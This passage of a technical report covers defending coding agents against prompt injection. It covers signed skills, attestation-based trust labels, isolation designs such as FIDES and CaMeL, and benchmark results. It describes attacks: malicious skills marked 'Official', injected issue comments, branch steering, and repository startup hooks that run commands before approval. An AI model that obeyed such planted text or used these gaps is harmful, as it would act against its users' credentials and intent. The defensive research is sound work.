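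In current proposals, signatures are one check among several. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, analyses skills and records the exact versions and hashes of approved ones in a lockfile. The lockfile has fields for attestations, and a skill's signing status contributes to its trust score, but Bhardwaj leaves signing to a later version. A signature should not raise an agent's trust label just because it raises an overall score, for the same reason that a Scorecard total should not raise the label.

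Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested signature checks directly. They took 327 ordinary skills and created malicious ones using six types of attack. A set of fixed rules checked signatures, hashes, versions and permissions, and searched for dangerous commands. They compared these rules with a language model that judged whether a skill's instructions matched its description:

| Check before a skill enters the repository | Malicious skills accepted | Harmless skills rejected |
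|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, including signatures | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model only | 42.9% | 20% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20% |

The 52.9% reflects the mix of attacks tested, so it doesn't estimate how often signatures fail in practice. Three of the six attack types involved missing signatures, altered files or old versions, while the other three involved deceptive text or excessive permissions. If every type were equally common, rules that caught all of the first group and none of the second would accept 50% of attacks. The more useful result is that combining the checks worked much better than using either alone, although the combination also rejected one harmless skill in five.

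### Authentic origin and harmless meaning

Badhe and Tiwari argue that SLSA and Sigstore are "fundamentally blind to the semantic layer" of agents. The objection is correct, and it applies more strongly to instructions than to ordinary code, because an instruction's effect depends on which model reads it and what else is in the context. A paragraph that has no effect on today's model might cause next year's model to act, even if the text and its signature are unchanged. Two skills can also be harmless separately but dangerous together, as when one reads private files and the other posts text to a website. Human reviewers can miss these effects too.

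Many attacks depend on a false claim about origin. Badhe and Tiwari gave a model several skills to choose from and added false recommendations, such as "Official Skill", to the malicious one. The model chose it in 45.6% of trials, while direct prompt injection in the description succeeded in 4.7%. These figures need some caution because the paper names two different models for this experiment. A verifier could catch a false claim of official status by checking the signer, without interpreting the rest of the text.

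Signatures also make it easier to withdraw trust. If a publisher is hostile, the user can remove that signer from the verifier policy, and every skill that depended on the signature loses its label. If only one version is hostile, the user can block its digest. Sigstore's certificates expire within minutes, so the user has to withdraw trust through the policy. The policy should also set a minimum version, because an old, vulnerable release still has a valid signature.

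Withdrawal comes too late for anyone who has already run the skill. It also doesn't remove notes that an agent saved after reading the skill. The program that runs the agent could find and delete those notes only if it had recorded which inputs influenced each one.

Checks on meaning are useful for rejecting skills, but they are a poor reason to raise a label. Bhardwaj assembled a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills and tested SkillFortify on it. SkillFortify flagged none of the harmless skills, but the published scores imply that it missed about 20 of the malicious ones. A language model used as a checker is also vulnerable because it must read the hostile text, which an attacker can write to influence both the checker and the agent.

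A verifier should therefore raise a skill's label only when the user trusts the signer to instruct the agent. It should use content checks to reject skills or lower their labels. A signature from an unknown publisher becomes useful only after the user has examined a version of the skill and decided to trust its publisher, because the verifier can then reject updates from anyone else.

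## Assigning and testing labels in a working agent

A working agent has to complete these checks as one procedure before the model sees the text. Nobody appears to have tested the design below as a whole.

### The procedure

With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, the ordinary program that runs the agent would carry out these steps:

```
start:
    context = 1                     the user's request counts as trusted

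read(item):
    bytes   = exactly what the model will receive
    context = min(context, assign(bytes, item))
    give bytes to the model

assign(bytes, item):
    if the agent wrote these bytes: return the label recorded at the time
    commit   = the source commit that contains these bytes
               (for a package, follow the chain to its source)
    if there is no such commit: return 0
    found    = all source VSAs for that commit
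    genuine  = those in found that pass every signature and signer check
    relevant = those in genuine for the expected repository and branch
    if relevant is empty: return 0
    if any in relevant reports FAILED or too low a level: return 0
    if the file has text older than the required controls: return 0
    return 1

write(file):
    record min(context, label of the file before the edit)

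act(action):
    if context < minimum(action): block, or ask a person
    if a file the action uses has changed since its check: check it again
    run the action
```

The program must keep its record of labels where neither the agent nor any project script can write. Otherwise a hostile script could raise the label of its own output.

The procedure labels each file separately, even though a source VSA covers a whole commit. *Assay* (2026), a design for tying claims about code to the code's contents, calls hashing the whole repository "sound but useless" because every edit invalidates every claim. Git hashes each file separately, so editing one file in tidecast leaves the other files' labels intact.

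The last check in `act` covers the time between reading a file and using it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* recommends repeating the authorisation check immediately before a merge or release, because a signed approval can be genuine but apply to an earlier version.

`assign` could run in existing software. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, lets a tool attach a label to each item it returns, so a file-reading tool could run the verifier and attach the result as the label. This would replace some very broad defaults. The framework's sample agent labels every repository file it reads as trusted, while GitHub's tool server labels every file from a public repository as untrusted.

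A tool should attach the label even when it is 0. The framework treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted by default, but other unlabelled content as trusted.

### Missing, expired, conflicting and unverifiable evidence

All four problems prevent a label of 1, but the program should record which one occurred because each calls for a different response.

| Evidence | Example from tidecast | Label | Response |
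|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The commit has no source VSA | 0 | Continue, since this is normal for most repositories |
| Expired | The verifier's trusted keys are out of date | 0 | Refresh the keys and check again |
| Conflicting | Accepted signers report Level 4 and Level 2 for the same commit | The label for the lower level | Ask a person to find out why |
| Unverifiable | The bundle uses a log format the verifier can't read | 0 | Update the verifier or try again later |

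An expired Fulcio certificate doesn't count as expired evidence if it was valid at the time of signing.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against letting one positive result hide a negative one about the same claim. An agent should apply this rule only to statements from accepted signers. Otherwise, a stranger could make every file in tidecast untrusted by signing and publishing a false FAILED result.

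### A session of 40 reads

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent makes 40 reads while fixing tidecast's clock-change bug. Under the strict policy, text counts as trusted only if a source VSA covers it, directly or through a package's chain. Under the looser policy, the agent's own edits also count as trusted if the context label was 1 when the agent made them.

| What the agent reads | Reads | Trusted, strict policy | Trusted, looser policy |
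|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged files at an attested commit | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Files the agent has edited | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Package documents with a complete chain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other package documents | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue comments | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Web page | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 27 (67.5%) | 33 (82.5%) |

Under the lowest-label rule, the first untrusted read lowers the context label to 0 for the rest of the session, so the two totals are nearly irrelevant even though both look good.

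The number of trusted reads before that point depends on the order. If the order were random, the 13 untrusted reads under the strict policy would divide the session into 14 stretches, and each trusted read would be equally likely to fall into any of them. The average number before the first untrusted read is therefore:

```
trusted reads / (untrusted reads + 1)

strict:   27 / 14 = 1.9
looser:   33 / 8  = 4.1
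```

In practice, the order would probably be worse, because an agent fixing a reported bug is likely to open the issue and its comments first. Its context label then drops to 0 before it edits anything, so all six edited files inherit that label, and the looser policy trusts only 27 reads, the same number as the strict one.

In Microsoft's implementation, one untrusted read has a lasting effect, which Microsoft lists as a current limitation. A developer can, however, explicitly drop the untrusted content.

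The alternative is to isolate untrusted text. If a separate model with no tools reads the comments, the web page and the three unproven package documents, the main model can read the other 33 items and keep its context label at 1. Isolation works poorly with the strict policy because it would also have to hide the six edited files, which the agent needs to read to finish the fix.

### How FIDES and CaMeL isolate untrusted text

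FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues designed, chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns something that would lower the context label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For a comment on tidecast, the steps would be:

1. The agent fetches the issue. The stranger's comment goes into a variable called `comment_1`.
2. The main model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, whether `comment_1` says that the error occurs only on the day the clocks change.
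3. The quarantined model has to answer yes or no.
4. The main model reads the answer and decides which file to open.

A yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text carries only one bit of information. FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source while refusing free text. This is in effect a limited form of endorsement. A malicious comment can still cause a wrong answer, but it can't use that answer to give the main model an instruction.

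FIDES also labels the parts of an action separately. The agent could post a reply containing a summary of `comment_1`, because the main model can insert the variable without reading it. The policy can still require that the decision to post and the choice of issue come from trusted text.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's trusted model writes a complete plan before the system reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then carries out the plan and limits where data may go. An attacker's text can supply values to the plan but can't add a step.

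Both designs work poorly when untrusted data determines what to do next. This is common in debugging, where the result of one test often suggests which file to read or which test to run. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer's screen, and their version retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also showed that it remains vulnerable to what they call branch steering, in which a fake button on a page can lead the agent down a branch that is already in its plan but suits the attacker.

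### Security results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent perform. The results below are for GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the percentages are the shares of ordinary tasks that each system completed when it was not under attack.

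| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy checks, no isolation | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, but average completion across the four environments fell from 84% without checks to 42% with them. Isolation in FIDES raised it to 50%. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, mainly because o1 was better at using variables.

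In some of the remaining failures, FIDES was right to block the agent, given the labels in the test. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the next step because the file was untrusted. A coding agent also reads and follows instructions from a file when it uses AGENTS.md. If an attestation could justify trusting such a file, the agent could complete the task without any change to FIDES, which is the best practical reason to look for better labels.

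CaMeL did worse in a later comparison. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an agent with no defence. The researchers reduced the number of retries from ten to three to save computing time, but this explains only a small part of the loss, since they cite a completion rate of about 35% with ten retries.

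An agent may lose less work if it can recover from a blocked action. *APPA* reports no successful attacks in 720 trials on the AgentThreatBench benchmark, where agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks. On a second benchmark, of long office workflows, one model completed only 35.0% of tasks without the plans that tell the agent how to proceed after a block. For tidecast, such a plan might let the agent ask a maintainer to endorse one comment or start a fresh context without it.

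### Isolation in coding tasks

AgentDojo's office and banking tasks don't represent coding well, because a coding agent may run dozens of commands and revise its explanation of a bug several times. Two evaluations use SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in which the agent's fix must pass the project's tests.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a quarantined agent read the bug report and pass on only numbers and choices from a set list. These give the type of bug, the expected size of the fix, and the suspicious regions of code by file number and line number. A planner that never sees the bug report writes three possible fixes. A judge that has seen the bug report then picks one, but can return only the number of that fix.

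The judge's choice can carry at most log2(3) bits, or about 1.6. In tests on 180 issues, no injected instruction made the agent create an extra file. The design doesn't prevent a false bug report from directing the agent to the wrong lines, and the threat model excludes such reports.

Hu and colleagues allow short text instead. Their Explore Agent reads the issue and can send the Safe Agent, which does the work, a hint of up to 100 characters at each step. They injected attacks into 232 issues and ran GPT-5.2 in three arrangements:

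| Arrangement | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Complete isolation, no messages | 0% | 0% |
| Short hints | 62.5% | 0% |

When completely isolated, the working agent fixed no bugs because it was never told what the bugs were. With short hints, it fixed almost as many as it did without isolation, although running two agents roughly doubled the price of each fix.

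The security result was weaker against an attack designed for this system. Hu and colleagues forced the Explore Agent to forward text optimised to persuade the Safe Agent, and 11 of the 232 runs (4.7%) ended with the malicious action. The attack never succeeded again when they repeated those 11 runs five times each, so its success seems to depend on chance. They offer no formal guarantee.

Under the lowest-label rule, a free-text hint from an untrusted issue has label 0 and would immediately lower the Safe Agent's context label. The short-hint design works only because it endorses any hint that is short enough and passes a detector. The typed reports of Jacob and colleagues are the better choice for users who want IFC's deterministic protection, but users who can accept a small risk may get more bugs fixed with hints.

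All of these tests assume that the labels are correct. For FIDES, the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, which is about as accurate as labelling can be. Hu and colleagues treated the issue as untrusted but let the Safe Agent read the whole repository directly, so a hostile AGENTS.md would have reached the agent without passing through the hint channel. None of the tests took labels from attestations, so the results show what an agent can do with good labels but not whether attestations can supply them.

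### Labels on the agent's own commits

Under the lowest-label rule, text that an agent writes inherits the context label in effect when it is written. If the agent has read the stranger's comment directly, its edits have label 0, even if it appears to have ignored the comment.

The label on an agent's commit shouldn't rise to 1 automatically. A signature can show which agent made the commit, but the agent may have copied or obeyed hostile text. Ada and Ben can raise the label by reviewing the change and merging it into main, where it gets a source VSA like any other commit. Until then, another agent that reads the branch should use the new text's recorded label, or 0 if it can't get a trustworthy record.

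A coding agent probably can't qualify as a SLSA trusted robot, which is automation that no single person can influence. Ada can change what the agent writes by changing her request. The text the agent reads can also influence it, and much of that text comes from people the project hasn't authorised. A fixed program that updates version numbers fits the definition better.

The agent also shouldn't count as one of the two parties in a review. If Ada asks an agent to write a change and then approves it herself, only one trusted person has taken part. It makes more sense to treat Ada as the uploader and require approval from a second trusted person, such as Ben.

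A project can enforce this separation outside the model. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a system in which agents write machine-checked proofs and a separate program, the gatekeeper, controls the repository. An agent can push its work through the gatekeeper and request a review, but it can't read the signing key or merge anything. The gatekeeper merges a commit only if a reviewer accepts it and it passes the mechanical checks. In tidecast, the same arrangement would stop an agent with Ada's permissions from approving its own change under her name.

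A verifier could check the label on an agent's commit if it had a record of the agent's inputs. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement that names a commit and links it by digest to logs of the sessions that affected it. The logs can include each tool call and its result, and the statement can list other documents that the agent used. The verifier could then look up the label of every input and take the minimum.

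The record would also help after an attack. If the maintainers later discovered that a comment was malicious, they could search for every commit from a session in which the agent had read it. But the search depends on complete logs, which a signature doesn't guarantee, and the list of other documents is optional. Kainan and Hershman describe a design but don't report any use of it.

### Permission to read and permission to execute

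An integrity label governs whether text may influence the model's decisions. Running a program from the repository needs separate permission, because the program can act without the model reading it.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows how easily coding agents combine the two. The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code on projects that the user had marked as trusted. In both agents, repository settings could make a program run at startup, before the user typed anything and without separate approval for the command.

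The researchers recommend treating the decision to trust a project like a decision to run its setup script. They also found that reviewing individual settings can be too narrow. For example, Codex asks the user to approve the exact definition of each startup hook (a command that runs automatically), but the approval doesn't cover the contents of a script the definition refers to.

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) proposes tying an approval to the contents of every repository file that a deployment or similar run is configured to read. If Ada approves tidecast's test command, the approval would lapse when someone changes a test or configuration file that the command loads, even if the command doesn't change. The approval wouldn't cover anything the program downloads while it runs.

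For a coding agent, the two permissions might look like this:

```
may influence the agent          label(text) = 1

may run with the user's          label(every file the program loads) = 1
credentials                      and the user approved those exact files

may run without approval         only in a disposable environment with
                                 no credentials and no network access
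```

The third rule matters in everyday work because an agent has to run tests on code it has just edited. It can run them in the disposable environment even if the files have label 0, but the output should keep that label, like the build log from a stranger's pull request.

### Acceptance tests

A developer can test the label-assignment code without a language model by building small repositories and comparing each result with an expected label. All of these tests use a policy that requires Source Level 4:

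| Test | Expected label |
|---|---|
| The source VSA lists only an experimental branch, but the policy expects main | 0 |
| Review lapsed in April, and the file still contains text from that period | 0 |
| A stranger's workflow signed the statement with a genuine Fulcio certificate | 0 |
| Another program changed one byte of README after checkout | 0 for README, 1 for the other files |
| Someone deleted the source VSA | 0 |
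| Accepted signers disagree about whether the commit meets Level 4 | 0 |
| An unknown signer reports FAILED, while an accepted signer reports Level 4 | 1 |
| The agent read a stranger's comment directly, then edited the file | 0 |
| Ada and Ben both approved a hostile paragraph, and the statement is valid | 1 |

The last result is correct, though it looks wrong, because the label records who agreed to the text, not whether the text is harmless. The developer should then test the rest of the system by having the hostile paragraph tell the agent to run a new script. The agent should still be unable to run the script with the user's credentials until the user approves it.

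Each test that expects 0 needs a matching valid case that expects 1. Otherwise, a broken verifier that labels everything untrusted would pass most of the tests.

### False trust and needless distrust

A label can be wrong in two ways. False trust means labelling text as trusted when someone the user doesn't accept could have written it without the required approval. Needless distrust means labelling text as untrusted when only accepted people could have put it there. As rates, they are:

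```
false trust        = items wrongly labelled 1 / items that should be 0
needless distrust  = items wrongly labelled 0 / items that should be 1
```

In the 40-read session, suppose that two of the three package documents without a complete chain had gone through proper review, that Ada wrote one of the three comments, and that the agent made its six edits before reading anything untrusted. Then 36 items should have label 1 and four should have label 0. The strict policy labels 27 items as trusted, so its needless distrust rate is 9/36, or 25%. The looser policy's rate is 3/36, or about 8%. A rule that labelled everything from public sources as untrusted would have a rate of 100%. None of the three produces false trust in this example.

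Needless distrust leads to extra approval requests and unfinished tasks, while a single case of false trust may be enough for an attacker to obtain a credential. A developer should therefore first set a limit on false trust, then compare the policies that stay within it by how much needless distrust they cause.

If a verifier never grants false trust in n independent trials, its true rate of false trust is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without an error. APPA's 720 trials without a successful attack would put the attack rate below about 0.4%, but repeated runs of the same tasks aren't fully independent, so the real limit is less certain.

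The lowest-label rule blocks some actions even when every label is correct. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that FIDES treats a path from an untrusted source to an action as strong evidence of influence, although the source may not have affected the action. An agent might read a hostile comment, ignore it and make the same edit it would have made otherwise. An experiment should count these blocks separately, since better attestations wouldn't reduce them.

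### Comparing attested and platform-computed labels

No published experiment appears to compare labels from attestations with labels that a platform such as GitHub computes from its own records. A fair comparison would give the same model the same tasks and the same action policy, and change only the source of the labels. It would need at least four versions:

- **Attested labels**, from source VSAs and package chains.
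- **Platform labels**, from repository visibility or GitHub's integrity filtering.
- **Correct labels**, which the researchers assign from their knowledge of who wrote each item.
- **No labels**, to show how often the attacks succeed without a defence.

The version with correct labels is essential because it separates failures caused by bad labels from those caused by IFC itself. If an agent fails a task even with correct labels, better evidence about the text won't help.

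The researchers would probably have to build the repositories themselves, since few public projects publish source VSAs. Building them would also provide a reliable record of every author and approval. The repositories should include old text, edited files, packages and comments, because a test on attested files alone would favour attestations, and one made up mostly of comments would favour the platform.

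The attacks should target the labels as well as the model. An attacker could edit a comment after a maintainer endorsed it, present a statement from the wrong branch, or use a stolen maintainer account. The researchers should also save the platform's responses at each read, because a later edit or role change could change what the platform returns.

Microsoft's framework has a mode that tracks labels and records what it would have blocked, but lets every action proceed. As a low-effort first stage, developers could run both sets of labels on ordinary work in this mode and examine the disagreements before testing real attacks in a disposable environment. The later tests would need to enforce the labels, because an agent often changes its approach after a block, and developers can't tell from a log of uninterrupted runs whether it would still have finished the task.
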